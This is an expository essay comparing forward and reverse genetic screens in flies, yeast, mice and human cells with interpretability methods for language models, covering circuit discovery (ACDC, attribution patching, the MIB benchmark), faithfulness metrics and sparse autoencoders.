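The first paper from the fly screen, *Mutations affecting segment number and polarity in Drosophila* (1980), reported 15 genes that alter the larva's segments when mutated. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus inferred from the defects that the embryo is organised on at least three scales: the whole egg, a repeating unit two segments long, and the single segment. Mutants affecting the two-segment unit have a defect in every second segment, which is hard to explain unless the embryo is organised in pairs of segments at some stage. They drew this conclusion without knowing what any of the genes encoded.

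The team also learned from the absence of one kind of mutant. They had thought they might find mutants missing one particular segment, which would have suggested that each segment has its own controlling gene, but they found none.

They were also surprised by how few genes they found. Colleagues had worried that development would involve thousands of genes and that a broad screen would produce too many mutants to manage. The 120 genes were about 2.5% of the fly's essential genes, few enough for the team to group them by how their mutants looked, assuming that genes with similar mutants work together. Later molecular work showed that the list included key members of several pathways through which cells signal to each other, and that many of the genes have counterparts in humans.

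Forward screens have also led to genes with no obvious connection to the trait. *Moving forward with forward genetics* (Khan, Raess and Hrabe de Angelis, 2021) reports on a panel of mouse geneticists who discussed the method's main successes. These included the discovery that the gene *TLR4* encodes the sensor for lipopolysaccharide, a molecule on the surface of many bacteria, and the discovery of *Clock*, a central gene in the daily rhythm of mammals. Finding the responsible mutation was once the slowest part of such projects. According to Khan and colleagues, the sequencing involved used to take more than nine years and now takes a few weeks.

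### Reverse genetics and the yeast deletion collection

A reverse geneticist needs a known gene and a way to disable it. In many organisms, the lack of a way to disable chosen genes held the method back for years. Nairz and colleagues tried to solve this problem in flies by using a chemical to cause small random deletions, then searching the flies' DNA for deletions in genes they had picked. They checked between two and eleven genes in each of 16,902 males and found two usable mutations. One almost certainly destroyed its gene. The other lay outside the protein-coding part of its gene, and flies with no normal copy of that gene survived.

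Knocking out a chosen gene is also difficult in the malaria parasite. Balu (2012), in *Moving “Forward” in Plasmodium Genetics through a Transposon-Based Approach*, reports that it took 6 to 12 months in the deadliest species, while inserting a transposon at a random place took only three to four weeks. A forward screen was therefore much more practical, even though almost half of the parasite's genes encoded proteins of unknown function and were natural subjects for reverse genetics.

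Baker's yeast is easier to edit because it readily swaps a stretch of its own DNA for a piece supplied by the researcher if the ends match. An international consortium used this to delete almost every yeast gene, one per strain. Giaever and colleagues described the collection in 2002 in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*. Balu cites the yeast knockouts as a great example of successful reverse genetics.

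To make each deletion, researchers supply a piece of DNA that carries a drug-resistance gene and has ends that match the DNA on either side of the target. The yeast replaces the target with this piece, and the drug kills cells in which the swap failed. The piece also carries a short sequence unique to that strain, called a barcode, so researchers can grow thousands of strains together in one flask and count the barcodes over time. If a strain's barcode becomes rarer, the missing gene was helping the yeast grow in those conditions.

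Yeast can live with either one or two copies of its genome, which allowed the consortium to identify essential genes. They deleted one copy of a gene from cells that had two, then made these cells produce spores, which have only one copy of the genome. Some spores therefore lacked the gene, and if those spores never grew, the gene was essential. Giaever and colleagues found that just under 19% of the genes were essential in rich medium, a broth that supplies most of what yeast needs.

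Roughly 80% of yeast genes could be removed without killing the cell, and for most of these the loss had no obvious effect in rich medium. This was a problem for reverse genetics, because a researcher could pick a gene, delete it completely and learn almost nothing about what it does.

Rich medium, however, is only one of the conditions in which the deletions can be tested. In the 2008 paper *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, Hillenmeyer and colleagues reported 1,144 growth experiments on the collection with different chemicals and environmental stresses. For the essential genes, they used strains that had lost only one of two copies. They found that 97% of the deletions had a measurable effect on growth in at least one experiment. Deleting a gene for making a nutrient, for instance, has a large effect only when the medium lacks that nutrient.

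This is strong evidence that most of the "useless" genes were useless only in rich medium. The exact figure is less certain, because a strain tested in hundreds of experiments will sometimes appear to grow slowly by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 400 experiments would produce about four false effects per strain, so the figure depends on how strictly the researchers separate real effects from noise. A measurable effect may also be small, and slow growth in some chemical is only a clue to what the gene does.

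Geneticists can use the same collection for forward genetics. To learn how yeast survives a particular poison, they can add the poison to the flask and see which barcodes disappear.

### RNA interference and off-target effects

Before CRISPR, many researchers who worked on animals used RNA interference to reduce gene expression. The researcher introduces double-stranded RNA that matches part of a gene's messenger RNA, the copy from which the cell makes the protein. The cell then uses pieces of the introduced RNA to find and destroy the messenger RNA. The method is quick enough to apply to thousands of genes.

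The introduced RNA may also partly match the messenger RNAs of other genes and turn those down too. These off-target effects are especially harmful in reverse genetics because the method depends on knowing which gene was altered. If an RNA designed against gene A also turns down gene B, and cells divide more slowly without B, the researcher will wrongly record slow division in A's row of the table.

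Incomplete silencing causes the opposite error. If a tenth of the gene's normal activity is enough for the cell, turning the gene down by 80% will have no visible effect. Gapp and colleagues cite both problems as reasons earlier large studies of this kind in human cells were noisy and hard to interpret.

A common check is to use a second RNA that matches a different part of gene A. This RNA is unlikely to turn down B as well, so if the cells now divide normally, A was probably not responsible. A better check is a rescue, in which the researcher adds a version of A with a slightly different sequence that makes the same protein but does not match the RNA. If this restores normal division, the effect came from A. Shi and colleagues also recommend combining several kinds of experiment before attributing an effect to a gene.

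CRISPR has reduced these problems but not removed them. Guides can direct cuts to the wrong place, and Khan and colleagues list these off-target effects among the things that still need improvement. Even when the cut is right, a cell line may have changed in some other way while researchers were growing it, as happened with the knockout lines that behaved as if they were short of oxygen.

### Measuring many effects of many genes

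The yeast experiments produced a large table of measurements, but only of growth rates. Gapp and colleagues wanted to know what else changes in a human cell when a gene is missing. They concentrated on tyrosine kinases, enzymes that relay signals inside cells and are common drug targets. They chose 56 of the roughly 90 in the human genome, each active but not essential in the cells they used, and succeeded in knocking out 55. Knocking out a few other genes as well gave them the 64 lines described earlier.

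Most of the knockout lines looked normal and grew at normal speed. The team had expected this, because many signalling pathways are idle in cells sitting in a dish, so they had planned to trigger the pathways. They tried 70 stimuli on unaltered cells, and about half produced a detectable change in gene activity. From these they picked ten that differed from one another and had clear effects. For each of the ten, they recorded which genes normally respond, then checked how much of that response remained in each knockout line.

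Cells without the gene *JAK1* did not respond at all to two kinds of interferon, proteins that signal infection to cells, but responded normally to the other eight stimuli. This result is informative because it shows both where the gene matters and where it does not. Cells without *JAK2* or *TYK2*, two closely related genes, responded normally to interferon, which surprised the team because earlier work had linked all three genes to the response.

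They found a similar split among four related receptors for a growth factor. Losing *FGFR1* or *FGFR3* weakened the cell's response, while losing *FGFR2* or *FGFR4* did not. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern may differ in other cell types. They repeated some of the measurements with a second method and got consistent results, including for some of the small effects.

Gapp and colleagues kept every knockout in its own line, so each additional gene meant another set of dishes. Perturb-seq avoids this by mixing the alterations together:

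1. The researcher delivers a pool of CRISPR guides to a large population of cells, so that different cells have different genes altered.
2. The researcher sequences the RNA of each cell separately, and identifies which guide that cell received.
3. A computer groups the cells by guide, averages the RNA measurements in each group and compares them with unaltered cells.

The average of each group of cells gives one row of the table, with thousands of columns, one for each gene whose RNA the researcher measured. Replogle and colleagues filled in their whole table this way. Averaging is essential because the RNA measurements from any single cell are patchy.

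Most work of this kind has used cells in a dish, which lack the surroundings they would have in a body. Luo Lab's *A Tale of Two Subunits—and 1,945 More Suspects* describes a March 2026 preprint in which Shi, Korshunova and colleagues used the method in the brains of living mice. They injected young mice with guides for 1,947 genes linked to disease, so that different cells in each brain had different genes knocked out. After three to four weeks, they measured the RNA of more than 7.7 million cells.

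The same knockout often had different effects in different parts of the brain. Neurons everywhere needed some genes, while only certain populations needed others, and neurons in the thalamus and midbrain were the most vulnerable. The researchers also compared *Grin2a* and *Grin2b*, which encode parts of the same type of receptor. In humans, variants of *GRIN2A* are associated mainly with schizophrenia, and variants of *GRIN2B* with autism and other early-onset disorders. When the researchers knocked out each gene in the same type of neuron at the same age, the RNA changes went in opposite directions. The usual explanation for the different conditions is that the genes are most active at different ages, but this result suggests that they also do different things. The work is still a preprint.

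The many columns in these tables all record RNA levels, and Gapp and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect changes in a cell that don't affect them. The brain study knocked out many different genes in different cells of each mouse, so it shows what happens inside an altered neuron but not how a mouse without *Grin2a* behaves. A geneticist interested in memory or sleep would still have to measure those separately.

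### What each strategy tends to find

Forward geneticists tend to find genes whose loss has a large and specific effect on the chosen trait. They often find several genes from one pathway at once, since breaking any of them causes a similar defect. The genes may be unfamiliar. The geneticist knows from the start that they matter for the trait, but usually takes much longer to work out how.

The usual reasons a forward screen misses a gene's role are redundancy, lethality and pleiotropy. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard expected to miss genes with a backup, and two of the genes they did find, *gooseberry* and *sloppy-paired*, have neighboring near-copies that reduce the effect of losing one. Geneticists look for such partners by disabling two genes together, including in searches for synthetic lethality, where only the double loss is fatal. The mother can also provide a backup, because she loads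 the egg with RNA and protein before the embryo's own genes are needed, so an embryo with a broken gene can develop quite normally.

Lethality hides a gene when the mutant dies before anyone can examine the trait. The fly team could study dead embryos, but it could not study a gene if the parents needed two working copies of it to survive. Balu reports that the transposon method could not identify essential genes at all in the blood stages of the malaria parasite, which have only one copy of each gene. When a gene has several roles, which is called pleiotropy, the geneticist may find the gene but see only one of them. Flies reuse many genes in different tissues, and a defect in the cuticle reveals little about what a gene does later in the gut or the brain.

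Reverse geneticists can more easily find effects that are small, that appear only in certain conditions or that nobody would have thought to screen for. They are also good at distinguishing closely related genes such as *JAK1* and *JAK2*, because they can run the same tests on each. A common problem is that a knockout has no visible effect, which was the usual result in yeast until researchers tried enough conditions.

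Reverse genetics has some of the same limitations as forward genetics. A backup gene hides the effect of a targeted knockout just as it hides the effect of a random mutation. Essential genes are also difficult to study with either strategy, and Gapp and colleagues excluded them from the start because cells without them would not have survived to be tested.

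## Starting from a behaviour: circuit discovery

Circuit discovery, the search for the components and connections behind a chosen behaviour, is the closest thing in interpretability to a forward genetic screen. But its difficulties differ from those of the fly screen. Researchers have a great many connections to test, and the answer depends heavily on how they test them.

### The procedure

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a workflow that several earlier teams had followed by hand. Spelled out in full, it goes like this:

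1. Choose a narrow behaviour, such as finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one that differs only in what matters. Here the corrupted prompt could have three unrelated names, so that neither of the first two is the right answer.
3. Choose a score, such as the lead of "Mary" over "John" in logit points.
4. Decide what counts as a unit: whole layers, attention heads, neurons, dictionary features or the connections between any of these.
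5. Replace each unit's activity with its activity on the corrupted prompt, and record how much the score changes.
6. Keep the units whose effect passes a threshold. These form the circuit.
7. Ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still behaves as it did.

Heads in a transformer are connected only through the running total. Every component adds to it, so a later head receives a sum of contributions, one from each earlier component. A researcher can alter a single connection, or edge, by replacing head A's contribution to what head B receives and leaving it unchanged for everything else. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feedforward blocks but about 32,000 edges, partly because researchers often count a head's several inputs separately.

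The last step measures faithfulness. A common formula is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the full model's lead is 3.5 points, the circuit's is 3.0 and the fully ablated model's is 0.5. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 83%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, uses a version of this formula to decide when to stop adding edges to a circuit. It keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

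Geneticists have no practical equivalent of this test. To run one, the fly team would have had to disable every gene except the 120 it had found and check whether the embryo still formed its pattern.

### Two circuits found by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the sentence about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

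The team worked backwards from the output, first looking for heads that affect the logits directly. They used what they call path patching. This method replaces a head's activity only along chosen routes, so the other heads still receive the original. The replacements came from matching sentences with three unrelated names. Three heads had a large positive effect on the lead, and two had a large negative one.

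The team then studied these heads one at a time. The three helpful heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, the team calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team called these heads name movers. The two harmful heads lower the scores of the names they attend to. The team speculated that this stops the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

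The team next looked for what directs the name movers to Mary rather than John. Path patching pointed to four heads that attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name. In earlier layers, the team found heads that detect the repetition. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. The circuit carries out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

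This was the most detailed account of a language model's behaviour at the time, but it was incomplete. The circuit failed the hardest of the team's own tests for missing components. The team also left the feedforward blocks intact throughout. Knocking out any single block after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all of those later blocks were knocked out together, so it needs more than the 26 heads.

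*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) applied a similar method to the same model, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The score was the total probability of the valid two-digit years minus that of the invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 percentage points. The corrupted prompts changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which makes the model's mistakes easy to detect.

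They traced the behaviour to the last four feedforward blocks and seven attention heads. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence. Two of the blocks then raise the logits of all the later years, and the final block mostly raises the first fifty or so.

Hanna and colleagues first gave the correct year only to this circuit and the 01 prompt to the rest of the model. The score was 72.7 points, about 89% of the original, which shows that the circuit is nearly enough for the task. When they swapped the inputs, the score fell to −36.6, meaning the model preferred invalid years, so it can't do the task without the circuit. The same circuit also takes part in some related tasks.

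### ACDC

Finding these circuits took a lot of work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching steps with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the units.

ACDC normally compares the circuit with the full model by KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The algorithm has one main setting, a threshold written τ (tau), and runs as follows:

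1. Start with the whole network as the circuit. Run it on the corrupted prompts and store all the activity.
2. Sort the components from output to input, and begin at the output.
3. Take one edge leading into the current component, starting with edges from the latest layers. Replace what it carries with the stored corrupted activity, and leave all earlier removals in place.
4. Calculate how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model.
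5. If the increase is less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component, until none is left.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20. Removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.22. This increase of 0.02 is below τ, so the edge is removed. Removing the next edge would raise the divergence to 0.31, an increase of 0.09, so that edge stays. Because the threshold applies to each removal separately, many small increases can add up.

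ACDC tests each edge in a network that has already lost others, so it doesn't fill in a column of the table of effects. The order of testing therefore matters. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results in one case.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC against circuits that people had already found by hand. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. However, the paper's reconstruction of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. Some of the edges it left out may be unnecessary, but the experiment cannot show how many.

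On the indirect object task, ACDC found nine heads in eight minutes on one graphics processor, using 50 sentences from a single template. All nine were among the original 26, but the run missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges, including some from those heads, but it also kept several heads that were not in the original circuit. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour could not have told which of the extra heads were mistakes.

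### Attribution patching

Testing every edge exactly takes one run of the model per edge, so a single pair of prompts needs about 32,000 runs of GPT-2 small. Attribution patching replaces almost all of these runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ (patched activity − original activity) · gradient of the score

The gradient shows how fast the score would change if each number in the activity changed slightly. Training software already computes gradients for every part of a network in one backward pass, which runs from the output to the input. The dot means multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the results.

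For example, suppose a head's output has just two numbers. On the original prompt they are (2, 1), and on the corrupted prompt they are (0, 1.5), so the change is (−2, 0.5). If the gradient of the lead is (0.8, −0.4), the estimate is

(−2 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) = −1.8.

Patching this head should therefore reduce the lead by about 1.8 points. The researcher gets this figure without patching anything.

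*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to edges. Its method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every edge using two forward runs, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. The researcher then chooses how many of the top-scoring edges to keep.

The formula assumes that the score changes in a straight line as the activity moves from its original value to its patched one. The gradient is measured only at the start, so the estimate misses any later change in slope. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the real effects. When they gradually moved the activity of the worst-estimated edges from one value to the other, the score levelled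 off, so the initial slope led to an overestimate of the final change.

A zero gradient is a worse problem, because it makes every estimate zero. This happens if the researcher uses KL divergence from the unaltered model as the score. The unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used scores such as the logit lead instead.

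Despite these errors, edge attribution patching recovered the hand-found circuit better than ACDC on two of three tasks. The method only has to rank the important edges above the rest, which it can do even when its estimates of their effect sizes are wrong. Syed and colleagues warn that circuits found by people are an imperfect standard. They recommend first using attribution patching to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the results on the Python task.

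Later versions deal with the bend more directly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, often five. This takes a few times more compute, but the total is still small. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025 there were many circuit discovery methods, and each team tended to test its own differently. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, using the models GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

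The benchmark avoids fixing one circuit size. A method supplies circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness *f* of each. It then calculates two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of *f* against size. It rewards methods that find components that help with the task, and higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and *f* = 1. It rewards methods that reproduce the model's behaviour, including any parts that harm performance, and zero is best.

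The two scores separate two aims that earlier work often mixed: explaining the model and finding only the components that get the answer right. The negative heads in the indirect-object circuit, for instance, matter for the first aim but not the second.

These are some of the circuit-model distances that Mueller and colleagues report. Blank cells are combinations they could not run because of the cost.

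| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen | Indirect objects, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | | 0.36 | |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

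The version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients that averages over points between the two inputs did best on average, but plain edge attribution patching did slightly better on the hard science questions.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, even though the other two methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is so slow. They also point out that exact patching measures each edge separately, and the effect of removing thousands of edges together can be quite different from the sum of their separate effects. They tested this on a model they had trained to carry out a known circuit. Exact patching ranked the true edges lower than random scoring did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). A version of attribution patching with integrated gradients reached 0.81, so measuring single effects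 more accurately evidently doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

Later work has improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark got good results by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that learns to prune edges by trial and error. After training on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, it found a faithful circuit for a behaviour it had not been trained on. This could save effort if it works widely, but the evidence is limited to one held-out behaviour in one small model.

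Choosing a behaviour and writing prompts remain difficult to automate. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that paired prompts are feasible for tasks with fixed templates but much harder to write for natural text or multi-step reasoning. Changing one name in a sentence is easy, but it is less clear how to corrupt a long argument, or which of the many differences from the original should count.

Some researchers now use AI systems to run interpretability experiments. Famous circuits are a poor test of these systems, because a system that appears to rediscover one may be repeating published work from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the "canonical heads" of the indirect-object circuit and refers to published work on it, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

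### How the result depends on the method

Conmy and colleagues had already found that ACDC's success varied with the score and the type of ablation. They measured how well it ranked the edges of known circuits over a range of thresholds, on a scale where 0.5 is about chance and 1 is perfect. On the greater-than task, it reached 0.85 with KL divergence but only 0.46 with the task's own score, the difference in probability. Using zeros instead of corrupted activity lowered the KL divergence result to 0.70. The well-known result with 68 correct edges came from a favourable setting, a single threshold with the task's own score.

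Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at the final test instead. They kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and changed how they measured its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's lead. Miller and colleagues found that:

- ablating the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads outside it gave much higher figures
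- resample ablation gave lower figures than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges
- ablating heads at every position in the sentence, instead of sparing the positions where the circuit uses them, gave lower figures
- sentences that mention the right name second in the opening clause scored higher than sentences that mention it first.

Testing edges at specific positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model, gave a median well over 100%. The circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This is not a better result than 87%, because the circuit leaves out something that normally weakens the model's preference for the right name.

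The percentage also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 points on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the leads first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Working out a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by dividing first. They also found that the percentage varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A few percentages were in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the full model's lead is close to zero.

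Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a program, so that the correct circuit is known. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. The edge looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Both results are correct. Conmy and colleagues had compared circuits found by resampling with a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the search and the reference, all three methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

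Miller and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the ablation to suit the question. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include in the circuit whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model chooses between two names. Differences in the question explain only some of the variation, because there is no similar reason to prefer one order of averaging over another.

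Later work has mostly responded by reporting more measurements. Mueller and colleagues standardise the corrupted prompts and score circuits of many sizes on two metrics. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks on each circuit because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. These steps make comparisons fairer, but researchers still have to decide which check is relevant to their claim.

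The choice of template is a separate problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers found indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 on one kind of sentence and tested them on others. Each circuit had 5% of the edges. These are the faithfulness scores, where 1 would be a full match:

| Found on | Tested on two people | Tested with filler text | Tested on three people |
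|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.07 | −0.41 | −0.62 |
| Filler text | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Three people | −0.03 | −0.37 | −0.85 |

All three circuits did best on sentences with two people and worst on sentences with three, even the circuit found on sentences with three. This shows that success on one template is weak evidence about "indirect object identification" as a whole. The scores were poor nearly everywhere, so this isn't a case of a good circuit failing to generalise. Plain edge attribution patching produced these circuits, and a better method or a larger circuit might score higher.

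### Many circuits for the same behaviour

A network may contain more than one faithful circuit for the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues tested this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each of its circuits as a standalone network and found 85 that always gave the correct output.

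They then tried to interpret each neuron in each circuit as a logical operation, such as "both are yes" or "at least one is yes". An average of 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit's activity, for a total of 45,543. When they started from an algorithm instead, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 places where the network carried out one of them perfectly.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the team left out the largest circuits to keep the search manageable. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

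The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If even one circuit works in the earlier layers, it can combine with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

These numbers may not apply directly to language models. A logical operation with two yes-or-no inputs has only four cases (apart from some added noise), so a circuit can match the network on all of them fairly easily. A language model has to give sensible probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens on varied text, which should rule out many more circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in larger networks should show why.

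How much this matters is also debatable. Someone who wants to predict what a model will do, or to change it, may be content with any circuit that works, as Méloux and colleagues point out. It matters more to someone claiming that the model gets its answer in a particular way. In the small network, a researcher who stopped at the first perfect circuit and the first interpretation that fitted would have had a complete and well-tested explanation, with no sign that thousands of incompatible ones would have passed the same tests. The title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests a milder possibility, that circuits with different edges may still reflect one mechanism. To find out, a researcher has to compare what the parts of each circuit do, as well as their edges.

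If a model has two separate circuits that can each do a task alone, it may still succeed when one is corrupted. In their reverse test, Hanna and colleagues corrupted the greater-than circuit and the model failed, so nothing outside that circuit could do the task by itself. The test does not rule out a smaller or different circuit that shares some of the same parts.

### Does a circuit hold in another model?

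The list of heads doesn't carry over from one model to another, because heads with the same number don't necessarily do the same job. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for each model instead. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* searched four models separately and selected a circuit in each. The models were GPT-2 small and three newer ones with three to four billion parameters.

It is harder to say whether different models use the same mechanism. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may work qualitatively differently from larger models trained on more data. One part of the benchmark tests where a model represents particular concepts. There, they used the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small and left later entrants to find suitable heads in the other three models.

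Geneticists could recognise human counterparts of the fly genes partly because the DNA sequences are similar. Components of separately trained networks can't be matched this way, so a researcher has to match them by what they do. For the indirect-object circuit, that would mean looking in the second model for heads that attend to the name that appears only once and copy it, then patching those heads to see whether the answer depends on them. A failed search would be hard to interpret, because the second model might use a different mechanism or the same one spread over several heads. Since even one small network can contain many valid circuits for the same behaviour, finding different circuits in two models does not by itself show that the models work differently.

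## Starting from a component: neurons and dictionary features

A circuit search leaves out every component that does not affect the chosen behaviour. A researcher who starts from a component has no chosen behaviour, so they have to find out what activates the component and then what the network can no longer do when they remove it.

Sharkey and colleagues describe this work as three steps: divide the network into parts, describe the parts and test the descriptions. In more detail, it usually goes like this:

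1. Choose the units, such as a layer's neurons or the dictionary features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the layer's activity.
2. Run the network on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate one unit most strongly.
3. Write a short description, or label, that fits these passages.
4. Use the label to predict the unit's activity on new text, and compare the prediction with the real activity.
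5. Ablate the unit or steer with it, and check whether the output changes as the label suggests.

The first four steps show only what the unit responds to. A unit can fail the last step even when its label predicts its activity perfectly, because later layers may not use its output.

Neurons are often a poor choice of unit because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. This is called polysemanticity, and it is the closest thing in a network to pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so no short label could cover everything it responded to.

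### The sparse autoencoder's equations

Bricken and colleagues looked for better units in the same model, which has one attention block and one feedforward block of 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity. An autoencoder of this kind has two halves. The encoder takes the activity x, here a list of 512 numbers, and works out how active each feature is:

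f<sub>i</sub>(x) = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>(x − b<sub>d</sub>) + b<sub>e</sub>)<sub>i</sub>

W<sub>e</sub> is a table of weights with one row per feature, and b<sub>d</sub> and b<sub>e</sub> are constant offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the features:

x̂ = b<sub>d</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x) d<sub>i</sub>

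Here d<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to minimise the average, over all the samples, of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the real and reconstructed activity. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

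The penalty is why an autoencoder may find meaningful directions. In the earlier two-neuron layer, "French" points mostly upwards and slightly to the right, say along (0.28, 0.96). Suppose that the activity on some French text is (1.4, 4.8), ignoring the offsets. A dictionary with the French direction needs only that feature, at strength 5, because 5 × (0.28, 0.96) = (1.4, 4.8). A dictionary with only the two neurons' own directions needs both, at strengths 1.4 and 4.8, which add up to 6.2. Both dictionaries rebuild the activity exactly, but training favours the first because its penalty is 5λ rather than 6.2λ.

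Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k most active features at each token position, where k is often 32, and sets the rest to zero.

Neither version uses information about what the rest of the network does with the activity. If ablating a feature later changes the output sensibly, the autoencoder can't have learned to produce that result, so the ablation is an independent test of the feature.

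### One feature from label to causal test

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. One of those features was active on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script, so the obvious label was "Arabic script".

To check this without relying on their own reading of examples, the team wrote a formula that uses the characters in a text to estimate how much more likely it is to come from Arabic script than from the training data in general. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5.

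The feature should also be active whenever Arabic script appears, but the label was less accurate in this direction. The feature was not active on the prefix "al-", which means "the", and a different feature was active there instead. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the formula was 0.74.

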